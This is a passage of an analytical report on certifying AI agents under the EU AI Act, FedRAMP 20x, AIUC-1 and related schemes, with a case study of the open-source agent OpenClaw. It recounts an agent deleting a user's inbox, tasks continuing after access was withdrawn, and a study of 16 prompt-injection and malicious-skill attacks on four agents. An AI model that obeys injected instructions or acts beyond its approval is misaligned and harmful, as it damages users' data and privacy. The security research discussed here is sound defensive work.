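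Many installed assistants also depend on a model that runs on another company's servers. The Act covers remote processing only if the maker designed it or had someone else design it. A general-purpose model from an unrelated company would probably not count as part of the product, just as it could be left out of a Common Criteria evaluation if the vendor submitted only the harness. The maker still has to consider outside dependencies in its risk assessment, but it may know little about how the developer trains or changes the model.

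The EU's AI Act covers the remotely hosted assistant too, but has no separate category for agents. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain that the Act treats an agent as an AI system and the general-purpose model inside it separately. The model may come from a different company, which has its own duties. The requirements for the agent depend mainly on what it does. A customer service agent may only have to meet transparency rules, but one that ranks job applicants is high-risk and must meet requirements on risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity.

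A general email assistant could move between these categories without a new release. If the owner of a small company asks it to read the job applications in the inbox and pick the best five, it is doing recruitment work, whatever its maker intended. The maker could prohibit such uses, but a certificate based on ordinary email tasks would not show whether the assistant ranks applicants fairly.

The standards that would turn these requirements into tests are late. In early 2026, only one of the seven main drafts, on quality management, had completed its public consultation. The standards bodies aimed to finish in the last quarter of the year. The drafters of the cybersecurity standard had done much of their work before researchers published the main surveys of attacks on agents. According to Nannini and colleagues, the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents.

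The EU then postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, through an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The delay gives the drafters time to add tests for agents. Until then, companies can sell agents for high-risk uses without meeting those duties. A seller who advertises a certificate of "AI Act compliance" in the meantime may have had no finished official standard to test against.

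Nannini and colleagues interpret the law's content more strictly, concluding that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the AI Act's essential requirements if its behavior drifts in ways nobody can trace. They recommend that makers begin by listing all of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and the people it affects. They also want limits on an agent's privileges to sit outside the model, where a laboratory could test them as part of the small, stable core that Patel considered certifying.

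### FedRAMP 20x and automated evidence

Under FedRAMP's older route to approval, a cloud provider writes a long account of how its service meets several hundred security requirements. An accredited assessor checks the account and tests the service, an agency agrees to sponsor it, and the assessor returns every year. Approval has often taken more than a year, and the documents start to go out of date as soon as the provider changes its service.

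In March 2025 FedRAMP announced a new route, FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the writing with evidence that software can produce and read. The provider shows that it meets a set of "key security indicators." For an indicator about how administrators log in, for example, the provider might run a script that lists any administrator account that lacks a second login step, instead of describing its policy in a paragraph. An assessor checks that the script measures the right thing, and the provider can then run it every day. FedRAMP aimed for automated checks to cover more than 80 percent of the requirements.

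The first trial did not require an agency sponsor and was open to services that handle low-risk information. It began in spring 2025 and produced its first approvals that summer, so these providers waited months at most instead of a year or more. Automation does not explain all of this improvement, because the providers were volunteers with fairly simple services, which would have been approved faster under any system. FedRAMP was also clearing its backlog on the older route at the time.

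Checking daily or more often is a good way to catch a changed setting. For an email assistant that runs in the cloud, a program could confirm every hour that deletion still requires approval, that the model is still the one the assessor examined, and that nobody has added an unapproved skill. A laboratory's report would miss these changes. The checks would be easy to repeat, though a volunteer project would first need someone to write them.

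Automated checks of the assistant's settings would not show how it behaves when those settings are correct. A program can read the approval setting in a fraction of a second, but somebody has to give the assistant emails and judge what it does to find out whether it summarizes them accurately or resists an injected instruction. Some agent certificates already on sale add quarterly tests of this kind. The provider also runs the daily checks on its own systems, so an assessor has to make sure the provider cannot simply report the answer FedRAMP wants.

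### Badges for projects and receipts for agents

Volunteers can already get one kind of process certification for free. OpenSSF awards a best practices badge to open-source projects whose developers certify them by answering a long public questionnaire. It covers, for instance, whether each release has a unique version number and whether there is a private way to report vulnerabilities. *agentic-security-harness*, a toolkit for testing AI agents, has a passing badge. To meet the requirement that the project be maintained, its developers wrote that it "is actively maintained" and mentioned recent commits and updates.

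Other answers link to the relevant file, so a reader can check them in a few minutes. This makes the badge more useful than a confidential report from an unnamed laboratory, even though no assessor vouches for it. The badge is reasonable evidence that a project has a place to report flaws and keeps track of its changes, but not that the software is safe. An email assistant could meet every requirement and still delete an inbox. OpenSSF states on the page that no set of practices can guarantee software without vulnerabilities.

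TRACE, an open standard that the Linux Foundation began governing in August 2026, provides evidence about what happened when an agent ran. The company OPAQUE developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and a research institute. Poireault (2026) reports in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* that the agent runs in a protected part of memory that even the cloud provider's administrators cannot read. The system produces a signed record of the software that ran, the policies that applied, the types of data involved and the tools the agent used. Altering the record would invalidate the signature.

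A certifier could use such records to reduce lag. If the certificate for an email assistant listed the approved harness and policies, a customer could check them against the record from yesterday's session to see whether the certified version had been running. If the model runs on another company's servers, that company would have to supply a record too. An old laptop running an agent may not have the necessary hardware.

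OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, said that widespread use of TRACE would let people limit what agents may do and "prove what they actually did." The second claim is more convincing. A TRACE record can prove that an assistant used its delete tool under a policy that allowed deletion, but it cannot show that the policy was sensible or that the user wanted the messages gone. In Yue's case, a record would have confirmed which version of the agent ran and which tools it used. To learn whether her instruction disappeared during compaction, an investigator would also need the text the harness sent to the model, and storing that text would mean keeping another copy of her private mail.

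## AIUC-1 and other certificates now sold for AI agents

A buyer of an email assistant needs to know how it responds to a hostile email, as well as its settings, which automated checks can confirm, and the tools it used, which a signed record can show. Certification under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, includes tests of such responses. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco startup, launched the standard in 2025 and also sells insurance for agents. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that AIUC began operating publicly that July with $15 million from investors. AIUC argued that companies felt pressure to use AI but did not know which tools to trust or who would be accountable if something went wrong.

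### Six families of requirements

AIUC-1 has six families of requirements. The descriptions below condense *AIUC-1* (an outside site about the standard) and *What is AIUC-1* (a summary by the consultancy CompliancePoint). The examples are hypothetical.

| Family | What it covers | An example for an email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Data policies, access controls and leaks | One customer's mail never appears in another's summary |
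| Security | Prompt injection, other attacks and unauthorized access | A stranger's email cannot make the assistant forward the inbox |
| Safety | Harmful output | The assistant does not draft threats |
| Reliability | Invented facts and unsafe use of tools | The assistant does not delete mail without approval |
| Accountability | Responsibility, oversight and plans for failures | A named person deals with a mass deletion |
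| Society | Misuse that could harm the wider public | The assistant refuses to run a phishing campaign |

Sources disagree on how many requirements AIUC-1 has. Aguardic, a compliance vendor, counts 49, while Cabahu's *axigetik*, an advertisement for help with the standard, counts 51, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls under them. They may have used different versions, because AIUC updates the standard every quarter. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) says a January 2026 revision clarified existing requirements and added controls for agents that speak. Frequent revision helps the standard keep up with new attacks, but it also lets two companies hold AIUC-1 certificates after meeting different requirements, so a buyer needs to know which version applied.

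A consortium of corporate security leaders helps shape the standard. Its membership has grown from more than 60, according to an early statement by the audit firm Schellman, to more than 250. Many members buy agents for large companies, so they have reason to want strict requirements, like the plant owners whom Anderson and Fuloria wanted to put in charge of industrial certification. But according to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose writer belongs to the consortium, the members also include Salesforce and Oracle, which sell agents. These two companies could favor requirements that their own products already meet.

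A vendor can meet some AIUC-1 requirements with documents alone. Aguardic distinguishes requirements that software can enforce from those that need only the right documents and processes. CompliancePoint says a company can satisfy the society requirements by either implementing or documenting guardrails. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser, a security executive who has written about compliance certificates for years, warns that documents alone can be enough in parts of both the safety and society families. He advises buyers to look up what testing took place in those two families. One certificate could therefore rest on hundreds of attempted injections for the security requirements but only a written policy for the society requirements.

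### From gap review to certificate

If the maker of the email assistant applied for AIUC-1, it would first choose which agent, tools and data the certificate would cover. Zeltser points out that vendors have this choice because the standard does not define "AI agent." Common Criteria gives vendors similar freedom, but there a Protection Profile can limit it.

A guide from the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes cloud security, describes the next steps. AIUC's staff help the vendor close any gaps, sometimes by writing missing policies or changing the software. AIUC then tests the live system for invented facts, prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe use of tools and harmful output. Finally, an audit firm reviews the evidence. Sensiba, an accounting firm that performs these audits, says auditors examine production code, configuration and logs, not only written policies. Sensiba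 sends its report to AIUC, which issues the certificate.

According to the guide, this process takes four to eight weeks, while Microsoft waited thirteen months for its latest Windows certificate under Common Criteria. AIUC-1 is much faster, but an assistant with weekly releases would still change four to eight times before its certificate arrived. The short schedule also limits how much anyone can examine.

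AIUC runs the certification scheme and also acts as its testing laboratory. One advantage is that vendors, who can choose their auditor, cannot look for a more lenient firm to run the adversarial tests. But AIUC tests products that its own staff have just helped to improve, and even honest testers may concentrate on the weaknesses their colleagues already know about. AIUC both advises and assesses clients, whereas Schellman, the first firm it authorized as an auditor, emphasizes that it only assesses them.

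Before they receive the certificate, vendors fix the weaknesses that the tests reveal. These fixes may be the most useful result of certification, as they were for many Common Criteria vendors. But a vendor that can keep fixing and retesting will usually end with a clean result, so that result shows little about how the agent would handle attacks the testers did not try.

AIUC also decides who may audit. Sensiba (2026) announced full accreditation on November 4, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers audits from the British standards body. Buyers could easily misunderstand the word "accreditation", because Schellman and Sensiba are both also accredited by ANAB, a US body that checks certifiers, but for the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. For AIUC-1 they have only AIUC's approval, and Zeltser notes that AIUC-1's claim to be a "standard" also rests on AIUC's own authority.

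After the first certificate, AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every quarter, and the auditor returns every year. AIUC-1 is therefore a form of continuous certification, and unlike FedRAMP's daily checks, it tests what the agent does. An assistant with weekly releases would go through about 13 versions between quarterly tests. If the third version began to delete mail without asking, customers could use the assistant for more than two months before AIUC tested it again. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser tells buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly retest.

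### What the certificates cover

Announcements from certified companies show how much the scope varies.

| Company | Date | What the certificate covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UiPath, which automates office work | March 2026 | Agents in three products, IXP, Agents and Autopilot | TechIntelPro |
| Fieldguide, which sells software to auditors | May 2026 | Its Field Agents | Fieldguide |
| KPMG, an accounting firm | August 2026 | One tool, aIQ Capture | KPMG |
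| BlackLine, which sells accounting software | November 2026 | Described only as a platform for "agentic financial operations" | Bramwell |

Each company was reported as the first in its category to earn the certificate. TechIntelPro's *UiPath Achieves First AIUC-1 Certification for AI Agent Security* (2026) calls UiPath the first enterprise automation platform to do so. Fieldguide (2026) was the first platform for audit and advisory work, and KPMG (2026) was the first of the four largest accounting firms. Bramwell's *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) reports a similar claim from BlackLine. Being first doesn't help a buyer judge how well the agents did. TechIntelPro also says the certificate covers UiPath's agents "including" those in the three products, which leaves it unclear which other agents, if any, are covered.

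KPMG gave the most detail. Its tool interviews the firm's professionals by voice and turns their expertise into material that colleagues can use with clients, according to CFO Dive. The tool went through more than 900 technical tests, including tests for prompt injection, invented facts and content safety. Aisha Tahirkheli, a KPMG principal, said the tests had found no critical or major vulnerabilities. She said the certificate was evidence of rigor but did not eliminate risk, and that not every agent needed one.

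That result is encouraging, but hard to interpret without knowing how many minor failures there were, how many tests of each kind there were, or whether KPMG had already fixed something more serious. A wiki entry also titled *AIUC-1* gives a larger total of more than 2,000 scenarios for UiPath, and Mindgard refers to more than 5,000. Larger totals do not necessarily mean harder tests, because software can reword one injection email a thousand times. If AIUC published the failure rate for each kind of attack, buyers could compare two email assistants even if both had passed.

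The certificate for aIQ Capture also applies to a fairly contained product, since KPMG knows who uses the tool and what for. Customers of Cursor and Lovable, two certified makers of coding agents, use their products on many different projects, so a test on one project may not predict how the agent behaves on the next. KPMG's announcement lists two more certificate holders, Fin, which answers customers' questions, and Harvey, which works for lawyers.

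A public registry could contain the answers to many of these questions. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) began letting companies add the AIUC-1 mark to their entries in its STAR Registry, which lists cloud and AI providers and their security credentials. The entry for the customer service company Ada, *STAR Registry Listing for Ada* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025), includes the version of AIUC-1, 1.0, and a date, July 22, 2025, but not the version of Ada's agent, its model or tools, or any test results.

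The entry also shows no renewal after July 2025, although AIUC-1 requires an annual audit. Ada may have renewed its certificate without anyone updating the page, but a buyer cannot tell. A buyer also learns little from a missing entry, because adding the mark is optional and open only to companies already in the registry. If AIUC withdrew a certificate, the company would look the same in the registry as one that had never asked for an entry. Singapore's label works better in this respect, because anyone can check whether a product is on the official list.

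Anyone can read the full AIUC-1 standard on AIUC's website, whereas UL charged hundreds of dollars for UL 2900. Researchers can therefore criticize AIUC-1's requirements, even if they cannot see how a particular agent performed against them. AIUC would have good reason to keep the exact test prompts private, so that developers cannot tailor their agents to them, but this is not a reason to withhold the results.

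### Insurance as a reason to be strict

Certification under AIUC-1 can lead to insurance against losses an agent causes. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, took out the first such policy in February 2026. Such policies list the agent failures they cover, whereas a traditional policy may cover an agent's mistake only because nobody thought to exclude it.

Supporters think insurance will make AIUC careful. Neely (2026), an adviser on technology governance, argues in *AIUC $40m* that an underwriter who has to put a price on data leaks and invented facts will discipline companies faster than a framework document could. According to Zeltser, AIUC's founders make a similar argument in reply to their critics, saying that AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents and so would harm itself by passing weak ones. The fire insurers behind the early UL had the same reason to want accurate reports.

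The critics object that one company, AIUC, writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. Zeltser considers this combination of roles the most important question about AIUC-1, and cites Zack Korman's argument that it creates a conflict of interest at every step. arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry in a catalog of software quality standards, also cautions that a single small company is behind the initiative. Zeltser's closest precedent is the credit rating industry, in which companies paid the agencies that rated them. This arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

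That comparison is somewhat unfair to AIUC, because the rating agencies did not insure the bonds they rated. The more of a loss AIUC would pay itself, the more unfair the comparison is. Neely repeats the warning that a $20 coding agent could cause $200 million of damage, and reports that AIUC has raised $40 million in total. AIUC could not pay for a $200 million loss alone, so it would have to cap its payments or pass most of the risk to larger insurers, as underwriting firms often do in return for a commission. Either would weaken its incentive to be strict, although the larger insurers would have their own reasons to check its work.

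Even an insurer that bears the whole loss can insure a weak agent by charging a higher premium, limiting what it pays or excluding the most likely failure. An email assistant that often obeyed injected instructions might still be profitable to insure if the policy excluded prompt injection. The insurer has an incentive to price the risk accurately, but customers see only a certificate, which looks the same whatever the premium. Neely advises executives to ask who underwrites an agent and what the policy excludes, which is sensible because they could learn more from the answers than from the certificate.

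AIUC's exposure also depends on whether certified companies buy its insurance. It collects fees immediately either way. If a vendor takes the certificate without a policy and its agent fails, AIUC may lose some reputation but has no claim to pay.

Loss data would help settle the argument, but neither Neely nor Zeltser cites any. The first policy is only ten months old, so even a complete record of claims would be too short to show whether certified agents cause fewer losses than others. The record would also miss any leaks that companies never discovered. To learn whether certification itself reduces losses, AIUC would have to compare certified agents with similar uncertified ones, but it has little reason to insure many uncertified agents.

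AIUC could reduce some conflicts more easily, without giving up the insurance business. It could pay an outside laboratory to repeat a random sample of its tests, as engineers did with the auditors' measurements in Gujarat. It could also have somebody else help clients prepare.

### The partnership with the AICPA

In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the AICPA, a much older organization that represents accountants in the United States, to develop a joint certification. The two organizations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). According to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), the certification combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, a report in which an accountant assesses a service company's general controls, such as who can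 access customers' data.

The Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's own magazine, describes the certification as a pilot and expects the full launch in early 2027, although the Professions Cloud writes that the partners have already launched it. A vendor that advertises the certification before the full launch is probably referring to the pilot.

Combining AIUC-1 with SOC 2 makes sense for an email assistant that runs in the cloud. AIUC-1 tests might show that a stranger's email cannot make the assistant forward the inbox, and SOC 2 would cover whether the vendor's own employees can read that inbox. The AICPA also has long experience overseeing auditors, which AIUC lacks. But SOC 2 has had trouble with auditors who compete for repeat business, and Zeltser writes that promises of "fast and easy" reports have threatened its credibility. The AICPA is now revising the SOC 2 criteria and accepting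 comments until mid-January.

The partnership would answer the critics' main objection only if the AICPA, or someone else outside AIUC, could also check the adversarial tests or overrule a decision to certify. More reports from accountants would not be enough. Accounting firms also have interests in the standard. Sensiba audits against it, while KPMG holds a certificate and has joined the consortium that helps write the requirements. In KPMG's announcement, AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani looked forward to "a broader assurance relationship" with the firm.

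### Tests of behavior and audits of management

Vendors of agents often advertise several certificates together, and the names do not reveal which ones involved testing the agent.

| Certificate or report | What an assessor examines | Are there tests of the agent's behavior? | Who oversees the assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | A chosen agent and the controls around it | Yes, at least quarterly | AIUC |
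| UL 3115 | Documents about a particular product | None in the process UL Solutions described in 2026 | UL Solutions, which does the work itself |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organization manages AI | No | Accreditation bodies such as ANAB |
| SOC 2 | A service company's general controls | No | The AICPA |

AIUC-1 has the most relevant evidence in this table and the weakest outside supervision, apart from UL 3115. ISO/IEC 42001 has stronger supervision, because an independent body accredits its certifiers, but its evidence is less relevant. A company could pass with an email assistant that obeys every stranger, provided it had a sound process for managing the risk and was still working on the problem. Zeltser recommends looking for both certificates, and KPMG has both. This is reasonable advice for a large purchase, but two audits cost more than one, and an ISO/IEC 42001 audit would not make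 up for shallow AIUC-1 tests.

The Cloud Security Alliance has its own set of requirements, the AI Controls Matrix, and its registry also accepts ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The Alliance also contributed to AIUC-1, so its decision to list the certificate is not an independent endorsement. The registry collects other assessors' conclusions, which may come with little of the supporting evidence, as in its entry for Ada.

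Public bodies have begun to take an interest, but some are at an early stage. *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is a policy paper on how to develop a market of outside firms that assess AI. It does not certify products. In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, announced a focus group on keeping agents identifiable and under human control (Constantin, 2026, *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*). The group might eventually contribute to a standard not owned by a company that sells certificates. Resilient Cyber argues that companies without a standard usually improvise poorly, which is a fair reason to use AIUC-1 in the meantime.

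### Who has not been certified

The AIUC-1 holders named in these announcements and registry entries are all companies, with no independent open-source projects among them. Money is probably one reason, since a project would have to keep paying for audits and quarterly tests for as long as it wanted to keep the certificate. OpenSSL found sponsors for a similar expense, but they paid for a module that stayed unchanged for years.

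The standard also assumes that an organization operates the agent. AIUC tests a live system, and auditors read production logs and check who is responsible when something fails. The volunteers behind an open-source email assistant may have no live system to test, because each user runs a separate copy with a different model, inbox and skills. A company that hosted the same code for customers would have the logs and the staff. It could apply for a certificate for its own service, but that certificate would not cover the copies that people run themselves.

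## OpenClaw: what certifying an open-source agent would involve

OpenClaw, the agent that emptied Summer Yue's inbox, is better placed to seek a certificate than most open-source projects because it has a foundation with paid staff and wealthy sponsors. But it releases a new version about every three days, and its users pick their own models, skills and settings, so a certifier would first have to decide exactly what to certify.

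### The agent and its foundation

OpenClaw runs on a computer the user controls. A program called the Gateway holds the passwords and connects the agent to messaging services such as Telegram. The user might message the agent from a phone, asking it to sort the morning's mail, and the agent then reads files and runs commands on the computer at home. OpenClaw's documentation lists connections to 30 messaging networks and 54 model providers, and some models can run on the user's machine.

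Users can also replace part of the harness with plugins that let software from OpenAI, Anthropic or GitHub run OpenClaw's loop. With the plugin for OpenAI's Codex, Codex handles compaction, the step that Yue suspected had removed her instruction. Two people with the same version of OpenClaw and the same inbox could therefore see different behavior at that step.

Peter Steinberger started the project in Vienna in November 2025 and joined OpenAI a few months later. The nonprofit OpenClaw Foundation now looks after the code and signs the releases. In its launch announcement, the foundation named ten full-time staff and listed the University of Michigan as its largest donor and OpenAI as another major donor. The foundation wants to be neutral between AI companies, but it wrote in the announcement that "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones", while he leads a team at OpenAI.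 OpenAI has promised to keep the project independent. A certifier would still want to know who could stop a release that Steinberger wanted to publish.

Snyk, a security company, counted about 1.6 million downloads of OpenClaw a week in spring 2026. That figure includes repeat and automated downloads, so the number of users is probably much lower. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026), the notes for one September release, lists 232 contributors and 1,245 pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.1* (2026), the notes for the release before it, lists 281 contributors and 1,186 pull requests. No laboratory could read that much code before the next release.

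### Vulnerabilities and malicious skills

By May 2026, OpenClaw had more than 100 entries in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities, five of them critical and 41 of high severity, according to Pirch and colleagues. The project itself reported receiving 1,309 security reports between January 10 and April 30. The maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid, including 95 of the 109 that were marked critical. Steinberger complained that some reports showed only that the agent could run commands, which it is designed to do.

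Some of those reports were surely worthless, but the maintainers also decide what counts as a vulnerability. An early 2026 copy of OpenClaw's security policy excludes attacks that rely only on prompt injection, unless they get around a permission check, a login or a sandbox (a closed-off environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach). Under this policy, the maintainers could correctly reject a report that a stranger's email had tricked the agent into misusing a tool it was allowed to use, though a buyer would probably regard such an attack as a security failure.

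The high count is weak evidence that OpenClaw is less secure than other agents. Many researchers are looking for vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, and the project publishes them alongside the fixes. A less popular agent might have just as many flaws that nobody has reported.

An outside audit by Trail of Bits, which also audited Go's cryptographic code, gives a better idea of the remaining problems. It confirmed 24 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, two of high severity and none critical. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a summary of the project's own account, identifies several recurring causes. The agent sometimes lost track of permissions as it passed a request from one step to the next, or checked one resource and then acted on another. A long task could also continue after the user had withdrawn its access. The maintainers fixed these problems in an August release and in an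 older maintenance version.

Skills have been harder to control, because anyone can write one. The security service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills in February 2026. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that more turned up in June, including two that stole information from Macs. ClawHub, the project's marketplace, now scans every skill before installation, and a command lets users check whether anyone has altered a skill since.

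The scanners also flag harmless skills. In about a month, the ClawHub team closed more than 700 moderation cases, including around 460 appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly marked as suspicious. Stricter scanning would lead to more appeals, and it could still miss a skill that starts misbehaving only after it has users, as the researchers' voice apps did.

### Sixteen attacks on four agents

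Pirch and colleagues think agents should copy the protections in operating systems. When a program on a laptop asks to open a file, the core of the operating system decides whether to allow it, however trustworthy the program seems. They want the harness to check the model's requests in the same way, treating the model as a user who might be fooled at any time.

In May 2026, researchers tested OpenClaw and three similar agents with 16 attacks. The attacker was either a person who could message the agent or the author of a skill the user had installed. Each test began with a fresh copy of the agent, and a monitor in the operating system recorded whether the forbidden action took place, so the researchers did not have to rely on the agent's own account. They tried each attack up to three times and counted it as a success if it worked at least once.

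| Agent | Protections it had | Gaps the attacks exposed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Basic policy checks, and a sandbox that is off by default | Access to passwords, settings and the agent's own code | 16 of 16 |
| NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper around OpenClaw | A sandbox around the whole agent, and network filtering | Logs that an attacker could alter | 11 of 16 |
| IronClaw, a version rewritten for security | Sandboxed tools, four basic permissions, and approved web addresses for some tools | Settings that an attacker could change, and access to other web addresses | 7 of 16, with 4 not applicable |
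| Nanobot, a deliberately small agent | A core loop of under 6,000 lines, and a sandbox that the researchers switched on | Skills that could read each other's data, and no network filtering | 7 of 16, with 1 not applicable |

Two attacks worked on all four agents. One let an attacker read another user's conversations, and the other made the agent send messages to strangers. None of the agents kept the output of one tool separate from the instructions for the next.

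The sandboxing results were more encouraging. Nanobot's sandbox blocked all five attacks on the host computer, and NemoClaw and IronClaw each let one through because of small mistakes. The NemoClaw results are useful to a certifier because NemoClaw is Nvidia's wrapper around OpenClaw. It stopped five attacks that worked on OpenClaw without the wrapper, and it did so without any changes to OpenClaw's code.

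OpenClaw's maintainers could reasonably object to its score. They design it for one trusted user, and they warn that anyone else who can message the agent shares its access. Eleven of the 16 attacks came from such a person. The other five came from a malicious skill, and the project's policy treats installed plugins as trusted. A Security Target based on these assumptions could classify most of the successful attacks as expected behavior, so OpenClaw could earn a certificate despite failing tests in the study.

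The researchers used the recommended default settings wherever they could, because most people keep them. Steinberger has criticized another paper, *Agents of Chaos*, for testing OpenClaw with its guardrails disabled and no sandbox. His objection to the disabled guardrails is fair, but the sandbox is also off in an ordinary installation.

### Drafting the certificate

The foundation is the obvious applicant. It signs the releases, has staff who could answer a laboratory's questions, and works with more than 30 organizations that might share the cost. It would probably count as an open-source steward under EU law, so it could not put the CE mark on OpenClaw. It could still seek a voluntary certificate.

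Whoever pays for certification might influence its scope, as OpenSSL's sponsors did. OpenAI, for instance, would have a commercial reason to want its own model in the evaluated configuration. It partners with Trail of Bits on the program that included the OpenClaw audit, so it has links to the agent, the auditor and one of the models that users attach. The 24 findings suggest that the auditors were not lenient, but a certification scheme would need clearer separation among these parties.

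A certificate for someone who wants to use OpenClaw for email might contain the following entries.

| Item | Draft entry | What the entry excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Version | OpenClaw 2026.11.3, identified by the checksum of its package | Every later release |
| Model | One named model from one provider | Any other model, or an unannounced change by the provider |
| Skills and plugins | None from third parties | Much of what attracts people to OpenClaw |
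| Settings | Sandbox on, and approval required for commands | An ordinary installation, where both are off |
| Users | One person on one Gateway | A family or team that shares the agent |
| Security claim | The harness blocks commands that the user has not approved | Harm from actions that the user has allowed |

Each entry is accurate and a laboratory could test the claim, but very few people would run this configuration. If the foundation advertised OpenClaw as certified, most users would wrongly think the certification covered their own copy.

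OpenClaw already has a command that warns users when their settings are less secure than the project recommends. With some changes, the command could compare an installation with the certificate, as Patel wanted for Common Criteria products. The laboratory would have to test the command too. Pirch and colleagues found that OpenClaw's security audit, which looks for dangerous code, recognized one risky instruction only if it was written in a particular way.

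The certificate would also have to list the settings that users leave at their defaults, because an update can change what those defaults do. Version 2026.9.2 gave agents with certain tools access to other agents' conversations, including those of other users, unless an administrator had restricted it. The release notes warned people who shared a Gateway to check this before upgrading. Someone who missed the warning could have much less privacy after the upgrade, even though their settings file had not changed.

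### Forks and model swaps

OpenClaw's license lets anyone copy the code, change it and publish the result. By April 2026, it had about 73,000 forks, or separate copies, on GitHub. Most are probably unused or unchanged, but a fork that changed one line of the approval code could look the same to its users while approving commands automatically. The certificate would identify the original package by its checksum, so it would not cover any of these copies.

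A company with a product based on OpenClaw could apply for its own certificate. Microsoft has built an agent called Scout with OpenClaw's code, and Nvidia has NemoClaw. If the foundation published its test evidence, these companies could reuse it for the code they hadn't changed and pay only to test their changes. Cisco reused Geomys' Go module in a similar way.

Changing the model requires much less skill than forking the code, and many more people will do it. The foundation could have several models tested and list them, but testing every model from 54 providers would be impractical. September's releases alone added support for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Muse Spark 1.3 and Claude Haiku 5.5.

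Some results should carry over from one model to another. Pirch and colleagues repeated the attacks on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, and most still worked, though some needed different wording. The attack that read another user's conversations failed with GPT-5.5 before the researchers reached their spending limit. These attacks mainly exploit the harness, so a fix there should help with any model. But a test of how an assistant interprets "tidy up" would have to be repeated for each model.

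### Calculating the lag

OpenClaw's *Release notes* list nine regular releases in September 2026 and ten in October. That is 19 releases in 61 days, or one every 3.2 days. If an evaluation takes T days and a new release comes every r days, then on the day the scheme issues the certificate

releases behind = T / r.

For an evaluation that takes a year, T / r is 365 / 3.2, or about 114 releases. T / r is also the number of evaluations that would be under way at once if the foundation submitted every release, and 114 is more than half as many as NIST was handling for all FIPS 140 vendors in late November.

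The table assumes that a year-long evaluation costs $250,000, which was the typical Common Criteria cost in the studies Smith cited, and that shorter evaluations cost roughly the same per day. Real prices could differ a great deal.

| Length of evaluation | Releases behind at issue | Assumed cost of one evaluation | Annual cost of testing all 114 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 114 | $250,000 | $28.5 million |
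| One month | 9 | $20,000 | $2.3 million |
| One day | 0.3 | $700 | $80,000 |

The foundation could save money by testing only one release at a time and starting on the newest when each evaluation ends. Year-long evaluations would cost $250,000 a year, but the certificate would be about 228 releases behind just before it was replaced. Twelve month-long evaluations would cost almost the same in total, and the certificate would never be more than about 19 releases behind. For a product that changes this quickly, twelve short evaluations are probably worth more than one long one, unless the dangerous flaws take longer than a month to find.

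AI may make short examinations more thorough. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that Trail of Bits engineers and OpenAI's models found hundreds of bugs in 19 open-source projects in the first week of the two companies' program. Trail of Bits quotes a maintainer who said the program found nine new vulnerabilities in four days, in code that had been audited the year before. OpenClaw would publish only one or two releases in that time. But Trail of Bits had cleared dozens of engineers' schedules for the work, partly because people still have to separate real flaws from plausible false alarms. That much work would be hard to do for $700 a release. The scheme would also have to review each report quickly, since even a week's review would add two releases to the lag.

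Counting releases is a rough measure because they vary so much in size. Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* lists 34 pull requests for version 2026.11.3 and 1,245 for version 2026.9.2. The contents of the releases matter more than the number. Three of October's ten releases included security fixes, so a user who stayed on a certified version from the end of September would have missed all three.

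### One release or a stable core

A single release is the easiest thing to identify. OpenClaw never replaces a published version, so a buyer can check that the package on a computer is the one the laboratory tested. A company with strict rules about software changes might accept being a few weeks behind the latest release in exchange for that check.

The foundation also offers a slower line for such users. According to OpenClaw's *On the Road to LTS*, the foundation publishes an "extended-stable" version once a month, supports it for at least a month and adds security and reliability fixes from later releases. With one certificate per monthly version, r rises to about 30 days. But a month-long evaluation would finish just as the next version arrived, and each fix in between would still create an untested version. Version 2026.9.37, from November 10, made 28 changes to a line that had already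 been retired. Evaluating one release therefore makes sense only if it takes days, or if the scheme can approve small fixes almost immediately.

Certifying a stable core would avoid some of this repetition. The core would contain the code that decides which tools the model may use and whether the user has approved an action. Some of OpenClaw's rules would suit laboratory testing. In a read-only session, for example, the model never receives the file-editing tools, so instructions injected through an email cannot make it use them. When a user approves a command, the approval applies only to that exact command in a specific folder, and any later change cancels it.

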